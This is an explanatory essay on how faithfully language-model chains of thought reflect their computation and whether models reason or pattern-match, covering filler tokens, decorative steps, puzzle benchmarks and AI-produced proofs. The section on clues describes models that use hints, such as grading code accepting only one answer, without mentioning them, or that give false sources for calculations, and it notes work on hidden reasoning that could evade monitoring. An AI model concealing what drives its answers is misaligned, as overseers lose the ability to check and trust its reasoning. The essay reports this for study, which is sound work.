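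Some later models do gain from filler text. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 answered fairly easy competition problems without written reasoning. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. Placeholder Latin worked equally well, as did repeating the problem five times. But the same model got 90.6% right with written reasoning, so filler provided only a small part of that benefit.

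*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examined how two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, process filler text. On questions that required adding two recalled facts, filler raised Kimi's score from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected if the model uses filler after the question to work on it. When the researchers copied the stored activations at the filler positions from one question to another, the answers switched accordingly. The calculation was therefore taking place at those positions, even though the text there was meaningless.

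Models can now do much more without writing out their reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese site 凤凰网科技, reports on tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but the results suggest that a leading model may not need its chain of thought on many ordinary problems.

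### Training on the wrong working

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the steps a model learns from have to be relevant to the problem. The group, led by Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace recorded how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored the maze cell by cell. For some models, the researchers shuffled the traces so that each maze was paired with the trace from a different maze.

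Because A* follows exact rules, a program could replay every trace that a model wrote and check whether each operation was legal and led to the model's path. These are the results when the test mazes were of the same type as the training mazes:

| Type of maze | Traces in training | Correct paths (%) | Valid traces among correct paths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | – |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 97.7 |
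| Without loops | From other mazes | 83.3 | 0 |
| Loops allowed | Correct | 56.2 | 81.1 |
| Loops allowed | From other mazes | 89.1 | 0 |

Irrelevant traces helped as much as correct ones on the first type of maze and much more on the second. As the researchers shuffled a larger share of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a consistent pattern matters more than a meaningful one.

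Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths didn't make the traces more reliable. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with loops, the share of correct paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to do this task without relevant working, but not that a model trained on relevant working ignores it. The validity test is also very strict, since one illegal operation makes the whole trace invalid. A model that got 99.9% of its operations right would write a valid trace of 700 operations only about half the time, and a trace with one mistake could still have guided the search. Language models also learn from far more varied text than these small models did, so the result is a reason for caution about their chains of thought, but it doesn't measure what those chains are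 usually like.

### Changing one step

A more direct test is to change a single step in a model's own chain of thought. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with open reasoning models in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, and an updated version of the paper includes several models from 2026. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, cut the chain off there, and had the model answer at once. They compared the probability of the model's original answer with and without the alteration.

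This alone would undervalue a check. If the earlier work is sound, the model already has what it needs, and spoiling the check makes little difference. So the researchers repeated the comparison after also altering the numbers in all the earlier steps. The score for a step is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

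Suppose a model solves the egg problem and then writes the check 6 × 10 + 8 × 6 = 108. With the earlier steps intact, altering the check lowers the probability of the answer 6 from 98% to 97%, an effect of 0.01. With the earlier steps altered, the probability of 6 is 70% if the check is intact and 20% if it isn't, an effect of 0.50. The score is the average of the two effects, 0.255, so the check affects the answer. If the probability with altered steps had been 20% whether or not the check was intact, a correct check that contradicted the faulty steps would have had no effect on the answer, and the score would be 0.005.

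Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On competition maths problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks, so apparent reflection can be decorative too. *AhaPro* (2026), a study of "aha" moments, also raises this possibility. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

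The researchers could also make a model use a step it had been ignoring. They calculated the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and added it while the model processed a correct self-check that it had written but not used. This could lead the model to follow the check and correct its earlier error.

Still, the percentages probably overstate how much of a chain is useless. The test measures a step's effect on an immediate answer, so it underrates a step that matters only later. For example, "Let me convert this to decimal" doesn't change the result by itself, but it can determine the next 30 sentences. Also, a model that can nearly solve a problem without writing won't depend much on any one step.

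### Resampling from a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) let the model finish its reasoning instead of forcing an early answer. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is written as 110, without a leading zero. In sentence 13 of its chain of thought, the model set out to convert the number to decimal instead.

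To find out whether that sentence mattered, the researchers did the following:

1. They cut the chain just before sentence 13 and had the model continue 100 times, writing a new sentence there each time.
2. They kept the continuations in which the new sentence meant something different from the original.
3. They had the model continue 100 more times with the original sentence 13 in place.
4. They compared the final answers of the two groups.

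The sentence would clearly have changed the outcome if 30% of the continuations without it and 80% of those with it ended in 19, but it would have been unnecessary if both groups reached 19 equally often. In the experiment, the model's expected accuracy declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal any of this, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion that sentence 13 started.

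The rest of the chain contains a real correction. The model converted the number to 419,430 in decimal and got 19 binary digits, which conflicted with its earlier count of 20. It noted the conflict, rechecked both conversions, and explained that it had wrongly counted a leading zero. Blocking the model's access to the sentence in which it had decided to recheck the 20 affected the later sentences that noted the conflict and explained the mistake, so these parts of the chain were connected as they appeared to be.

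Across the study, sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, influenced the final answer more than sentences that contained a recalled fact or a calculation. This suggests that some "wait" sentences do change the answer, though the change can be harmful as well as helpful.

The main results cover only 20 chains by one 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers also chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and looked only at sentences before its answer had settled. A single sentence can easily change the result in such cases. This helps reconcile the study with Zhao and colleagues' finding that many steps are decorative, since a sentence has little effect if the model would reach the same answer through almost any line of reasoning.

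### Clues that the chain doesn't mention

These experiments all test whether the written steps affect the answer, but a chain of thought can also leave out something that affected it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models similar questions with and without a feature that biased the answer. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* reports that the feature changed the models' answers but that their chains of thought didn't mention it.

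Anthropic ran tests of this kind on its reasoning models in 2025. The researchers gave Claude a multiple-choice question that was too hard for it, along with a clue to the answer. One clue was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Another was grading code that accepted only A. If the model then chose A, it had probably used the clue, but its chain of thought often contained no mention of this.

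METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reproduced the result and pointed out that these clues were too easy. A model can use the clue "the answer is A" without writing anything, so there is no reason to expect its scratchpad to mention it. METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and used maths questions whose answers were hard to guess. In one clue, an email says that the answer is 4 more than the solution to a riddle. In the riddle, a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, so the piece was 11 inches long and the answer to the maths question is 15.

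METR collected 21,272 chains of thought in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 or Qwen3 235B had used a clue that the model couldn't work out without writing out its reasoning. Only three plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out.

That result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In METR's illustration, the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that the instruction to multiply 8 by 2 came in a dream, then correctly works out 23. METR counts this chain as faithful under the relaxed definition because it shows the calculation, even though it gives a false source for the numbers. When METR counted a chain as faithful only if it acknowledged the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even on difficult clues. The relaxed definition is more useful for catching errors because a reader who can see the calculation can check it.

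METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because without it Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. The prompt may have made the chains of thought more explicit than usual, but the results held up when METR tried prompts meant to make models hide their reasoning.

Chains can also be unfaithful when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to standard questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another and also say yes when asked the reverse, with a different plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be what led to the answer. Reasoning models did this less than ordinary ones, but still did it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another comparison in which reasoning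 models were much more faithful, though that comparison tested only hints about what someone else believed.

### Are the written steps thoughts?

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should stop calling a model's chain of thought "thinking". The paper accepts that this text improves answers but denies that readers can rely on its apparent meaning. Models learned from human writing, so "hmm" and "aha" may only imitate how people write when they work something out. Training then rewards the answer regardless of the text before it.

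They suggest thinking of the chain as an addition to the prompt. If T is the task and A is the added text, A is useful whenever

P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

This condition doesn't require A to be true, relevant or readable, so A could be English, a mixture of languages or a row of dots. This is part of Kambhampati's wider theory that models retrieve solutions approximately rather than derive them.

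Kambhampati and colleagues cite their own experiment with people who couldn't check a model's answers themselves. Showing these people the chain of thought, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers recommend checking the solution instead of judging it by how sensible the working sounds.

That is good advice, but part of their argument goes too far. They say a person's "aha" can signal a sudden change of mind, whereas a model has no such internal state and the word only adds to its context. But researchers have used a model's activations to predict whether its next answer would be correct, before the model wrote it. A "wait" could reflect such information, even if it often doesn't.

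How much a model relies on its written chain of thought probably depends on how hard the problem is for that model. A model that can add two numbers in a single pass may not need the steps it writes, but one that has to track cups through 1,000 rearrangements needs to write down its progress. METR's findings fit this account, and so does the large gap between Claude Opus 4.5's results with filler and with written reasoning. As models improve, they need written steps for fewer problems, so GPT-6 Astra may not need them for some problems that a 2025 model could solve only by writing out its reasoning.

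People's accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable too. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position. A model does something similar when it follows a clue and then gives a different reason for its answer.

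But the shoppers explained their choice afterwards, while a model writes its chain of thought before the answer and can use it to reach that answer. A closer comparison is a person doing a long sum on paper. The figures on the page are usually part of the calculation, even if the person couldn't explain why they checked one line and not another.

Outside researchers can't run most of these tests on the strongest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI released a "rewritten summary" even for its model's celebrated geometry proof of May 2026, and that two human experts had produced the summary with help from another OpenAI model. A reader of such a summary can follow the argument but can't tell which false starts it leaves out or whether a correction in it changed the result.

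## Is this reasoning or pattern matching?

The answer depends on the definition of reasoning. The strongest models of 2026 reach new and correct conclusions through long chains of steps, which is reasoning in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether they can apply a procedure they know to every case it covers, and nobody has shown that they reason the way people do. The best-known sceptical studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

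### What people mean by reasoning

Quanta Magazine defines reasoning, in the everyday sense, as arriving at a sound conclusion by linking steps that follow from each other. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) add in *GSM-Symbolic* that the goal has to be new to the reasoner, because otherwise someone who had memorised the steps would qualify. Tal Linzen, who studies language models at New York University and Google, cares less about whether a system's behaviour is called reasoning than about whether the system applies an algorithm reliably. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI makes the bolder claim that the company's model is "reasoning like a human would".

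Whether something counts as reasoning depends on which of these definitions is used. A pocket calculator reliably applies the rules of arithmetic to any numbers that fit on its screen, but it doesn't work the way people do. An accountant adding up a long column by hand reasons like a person but may get a different total the second time. A model could meet the everyday definition by proving a new theorem, yet fail Linzen's because it would still lose its place in a children's puzzle.

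"Pattern matching" is just as vague. At its crudest, it means that a model finds a stored problem like the one it has to solve and copies the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest instead that models match a question to more abstract patterns of steps from their training, without understanding the concepts involved. Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group trained models on working that belonged to the wrong mazes, calls the process "approximate retrieval" and places it between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

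In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" misled themselves about what it did. McDermott advised calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. The same exercise is useful here because most of the experiments make sense without the word "reasoning".

### Word problems with new numbers and irrelevant facts

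Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, took 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and turned each into a template, so that a program could change the names and numbers. They made 50 versions of each problem, which gave them 50 tests of 100 questions. They also wrote versions with extra conditions, and versions with a remark that sounds relevant but isn't. These are the average scores for five of the 25 models, in per cent:

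| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The second column of scores attracted much of the attention, because new numbers in a problem shouldn't matter to someone who understands it. But the effect is small for the better models, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't statistically significant under another team's assumptions. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was at the high end of the range, which suggests that some of those questions had leaked into training data.

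The researchers were also struck by how much each model's score varied from one set of 100 questions to the next, but ordinary unreliability would explain that. If a solver gets each question right 79% of the time, independently, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4.1 percentage points. Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of about 3.0 points. So the variation shows that the model makes mistakes, but not that pattern matching causes them.

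The irrelevant remarks are better evidence. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another, o1-preview had to add up today's prices and was told that prices had been 10% lower last year. It wrongly took 10% off today's prices.

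This looks like a habit from school problems, in which nearly every number has a use. The adults who kept using Luchins's long recipe for measuring water had the same habit, and children may well have it too, but Mirzadeh and colleagues give no figures for people on their problems. The habit was weaker in the reasoning models. The irrelevant remarks lowered o1-preview's score by 15 points and GPT-4o's by 32, and the extra conditions hardly affected o1-preview. In 2025, Gema and colleagues found that irrelevant details still misled stronger reasoning models asked to count an apple and an orange.

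An error like this is hard to catch by checking, because every calculation in the kiwi solution is right and 185 is a plausible number of kiwis. To find the mistake, a model has to re-examine its reason for subtracting the five.

### Apple's puzzles

In 2025, several of the same researchers turned to puzzles that they could make steadily harder. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four, of which the Tower of Hanoi became the most famous. The player has to move a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard method is to move the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the others on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

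M(N) = 2 · M(N − 1) + 1 = 2^N − 1

so 3 disks take 7 moves, 7 disks take 127 and 8 disks take 255. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and getting actors and their agents across a river without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there. Models attempted each size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move.

Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed on large ones. The AI critic Gary Marcus points out in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 7-disk puzzle less than 80% of the time and the 8-disk puzzle almost never.

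Occasional slips would not produce such a sudden drop. If a model solves 7 disks (127 moves) 80% of the time, and has the same small chance of error at every move, it should solve 8 disks (255 moves) about 64% of the time. A model that solves 7 disks half the time should still solve 8 disks about a quarter of the time. The models' chains of thought also became shorter as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although the models had plenty of tokens left.

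Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, for both the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers. By Linzen's standard, this is the most damaging result in the paper.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle but went wrong before move 50 in the 12-disk version. The shortest 12-disk solution begins with all 1,023 moves of the 10-disk solution, so a solver following the standard method would have no reason to fail earlier in the larger puzzle.

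Claude's chains of thought also show that it handled errors differently depending on the puzzle's difficulty. On easy puzzles, it often found the right solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium ones, it tried wrong solutions first and found the right one later. On the hardest, it often settled on a wrong solution early and spent its remaining tokens on it instead of changing its approach.

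### Were the puzzles a fair test?

Critics replied within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus mostly wrote, made three main objections.

One objection was that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for a 12-disk solution but not for 13 disks. That was a good reason to ignore the largest puzzles, and Apple's researchers removed everything above 12 disks. But an 8-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit. Lawsen suggests instead that models cut their answers short, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". That can't explain most of the failures in Apple's data, because the models typically made an illegal move before stopping. With 8 disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40.

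The objection about the river puzzle was right. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving it. The revised paper leaves those cases out. Its conclusion still holds, because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. This shows that the models knew the method, but Apple's researchers had already given them the method and found that they couldn't carry it out. Programs for the puzzle are also common online, so writing one is a poor test of whether a model reasons or retrieves.

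The two sides also disagree about why models managed 100 moves of the Tower of Hanoi but only about four of the river puzzle. Apple's researchers suspect that models had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training. Lawsen argues that solution length is a bad measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while puzzles with many possible moves require search. Both explanations fit the data, but a shortage of examples seems less likely because the river puzzle with three pairs is a classic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, similarly argue that the Tower of Hanoi tests bookkeeping more than reasoning.

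Keeping track of the disks still matters for catching errors, since a solver that loses track can't detect an illegal move. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model running without a chain of thought, played the 7-disk puzzle correctly for 22 moves, then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with illegal moves until move 63, where it reported that all the disks had reached the last peg, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves to solve.

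Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" because they reflected a quirk in how older models had been trained. He said models from GPT-5.5 on no longer have the problem. This is plausible, because by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could play long, unfamiliar games almost perfectly when it kept its earlier reasoning, and such games require keeping accurate track of many details. But Bubeck works for the company that makes these models, and he gave no figures.

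No one seems to have published a rerun of Apple's tests on GPT-5.5 or any later model. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) revisited two of the puzzles, but only with models of that time. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses all four to train small models, including the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. A rerun would be cheap, and the most useful test would be the version that gives the model the algorithm. If a 2026 model can follow written instructions for 1,023 moves without an error, the claim that reasoning models can't execute an algorithm is out of date.

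### Small models and surface shortcuts

It is hard to tell whether a large model's training text included something like a test question, because that text is enormous and usually secret. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes how Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University avoided this problem in 2025 by training a small model from scratch. The model learned simple operations on letters, such as replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, or moving the last letter of a word to the front, so that APPLE becomes EAPPL.

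The researchers called the model's chain of thought a "brittle mirage" because the model did well on cases like those in its training but failed quickly on others. After training on four-letter words, it did badly on words of three or five letters, and sometimes added or removed letters to make the usual number of steps fit. It also failed when it had to use a different rule from the one it had learned.

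That is good evidence that a model can write convincing steps without having learned the general rule, but much weaker evidence about large models. A system trained only on four-letter words can't learn that length doesn't matter, whereas a commercial model has been trained on text of every length and thousands of kinds of task. The dispute is about how far a large model's training extends, which the experiment can't show.

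The researchers also gave the example of a commercial Gemini model that was asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year. It worked out that 1776 is divisible by 4 and is therefore a leap year, then concluded in the next sentence that it was a normal year, without correcting the contradiction. When The Decoder's reporter tried the question on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both got it right. One question proves little either way, but newer models can typically answer the published examples in this debate.

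Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and her colleagues found that reasoning models scored very well on visual puzzles built to test abstract reasoning, but partly by using what the researchers called "surface-level 'shortcuts'". For example, if the rule in a puzzle is to keep the largest shape, and the largest shape in every example is also red, a model could get the right answers by keeping the red shape. It would then fail when the largest shape was blue.

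Some shortcuts are sound. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of colouring the points of a network with two colours so that no two connected points match. Anyone who spots a loop with an odd number of points knows it can't be done, and a theorem guarantees that this shortcut always works. Surface shortcuts have no such guarantee, and you can't tell from the score which kind the model used.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives examples from the spring 2026 models. In one unfamiliar game, GPT-5.5 correctly noted a mirror effect but never acted on it, and kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In another game, Claude Opus 4.7 instead settled on a false theory about a timer and spent its opening moves clicking on things to fit it. Both models were matching a new situation to familiar ones, as people do, but they were slow to drop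 a bad match. The much higher scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 suggest that this had improved a great deal by autumn.

### The new theorems

In an Epoch AI interview, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models hadn't really succeeded on problems that require creativity. That became hard to maintain in May 2026, when an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. His grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The maximum would then be n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. The model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n.

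Alon and colleagues checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). They report that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then improved the presentation with the help of another OpenAI model. Some of the main tools were already in the literature. One can derive Erdős's grid from the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new idea was to replace these numbers with a sequence of ever more complicated number systems, which people had already studied for other reasons.

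A column from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) plays down the originality of the model's work. It says that the model used known strategies and added the willingness to assume Erdős was wrong and keep going until something worked. The column also says that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity. Starting from the unpopular assumption was itself a change of approach, and the problem had needed that change for decades.

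*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes another system that later arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. The system, a harness running Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, took 15 rounds and carried its objections and failed attempts forward from each round to the next. The people running it already knew that the conjecture was false, so this is weaker evidence of originality, but it does show a system using its failures to choose a new direction.

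A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof within a day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

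The unit distance proof is better evidence of a model's own reasoning than the Riemann proof, because a model produced it alone, with no proof checker. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes months of expert guidance behind the Riemann proof. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because Lean checked every step, the finished proof would be flawless even if Claude had made thousands of mistakes along the way. Epoch AI counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if the core ideas unambiguously came from the AI, and it has refused to count another joint result for that reason.

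There were many other successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a count posted on LessWrong by the user djbinder in December 2026, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so AI's success doesn't seem to come mainly from trying examples until one breaks a conjecture.

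The crudest pattern-matching claim, that models just copy known answers, is therefore false, because nobody had solved these problems before. *GSM-Symbolic* claims that models only try to replicate steps from their training. That is also hard to defend for the strongest models, unless "steps" means small, standard moves. Human proofs consist largely of standard moves too, and the achievement is finding the right ones and putting them in order.

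The unit distance result doesn't refute Kambhampati's theory, because approximate retrieval allows a model to combine familiar pieces into something new. He called these "wondrous times" when asked about the result, and sees no conflict with his view. But no new theorem could refute a theory that permits any new combination of known pieces, so the theory's value depends on how well it predicts where models will fail.

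Doubts about reliability also remain. A theorem shows that one attempt succeeded, but not how many others failed or whether the model could tell the successful attempt from the failed ones. In the same autumn, models of similar strength submitted wrong proofs to First Proof, and OpenAI had to withdraw three of its manuscripts. A correct proof also can't settle whether models reason like people, just as a computer's defeat of Garry Kasparov by brute-force search didn't show that it thought about chess as he did.

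### What each view implies about catching errors

Kambhampati thinks training extends an "inference horizon", the length of working over which a model can successfully imitate a procedure. If that is right, a model should catch errors in the kinds of problem for which its training included many checkable examples, and its ability to check its work should fail at about the same point as its ability to solve the problem. He and Mitchell both point out that many of the best systems rely on ordinary software to guide the model and verify its output. The weaker self-monitoring that Li and Kargupta's team saw on open-ended problems fits this account. The unit distance proof fits it less well, since Bubeck says no outside checker was involved.

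Mitchell worries that a model can be right for the wrong reasons. She accepts that reasoning models work, and compares them to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is useful although nobody knows quite how it works. But she wants models to reach the right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust answers they can't verify. Her view implies that a model that solved a problem with a shortcut will often use the same shortcut to check its answer and approve it. Its checking would look excellent on familiar tests but fail without warning when the shortcut fails. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to test error detection on problems altered so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

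For Linzen, the question is whether a procedure works every time, and checking a proof is a procedure. Arkoudas and Batzoglou provide the most direct evidence on whether models can do it reliably. They had 24 models, released from late 2024 onwards, write and check proofs in a very simple logical language, in which a program can find the first real mistake. The problems have no subject matter, so knowing facts doesn't help. Models often made an inference in their own proof but rejected it when the researchers showed it to them separately, and even the best models did this.

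These models could evidently apply the rule but didn't do so consistently. If they had misunderstood it, they would have accepted the step in both places. Taking each step out of the proof and asking about it alone may therefore help. Tsui had found that moving models' real errors into a user's message rarely helped, but those messages also included the rest of the faulty working.

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. He accepts that many people also fail at the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi, but says they fail for lack of memory, which computers have plenty of, and that we built calculators because we make such mistakes. Iman Mirzadeh of Apple, who shares his view, told him the argument was that the models' written steps aren't logical, not that people have no limits.

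After the 2025 USAMO test, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* that the important challenge was to get models to say "I give up" when they can't solve a problem, rather than to get them to solve more problems. They had seen no evidence that any prompt helped. They also argued that systems which write proofs for a formal checker avoid the problem.

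The second part has held up very well, and the Riemann proof is the best example so far. The first part was accurate in early 2025 but is now too strong. DeepSeek trained a model to report the flaws in its own proofs later that year, and Anthropic's Siege left half of its First Proof problems blank when wrong answers carried a penalty. Giving up at the right moment is still far from routine, but it appears to respond to training and incentives, which one wouldn't expect if this kind of system were incapable of it.

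Bubeck expects the model itself to do the checking. When Quanta Magazine asked whether Lean had verified the unit distance proof along the way, he answered that people don't use Lean when they reason either. On this view, catching errors is part of reasoning and improves with it, and studies of older models are a poor guide to future ones. The rapid gains of 2026 support this view. But the comparison with people is less reassuring than he suggests, because mathematicians make mistakes they can't see and rely on colleagues and referees to find them.
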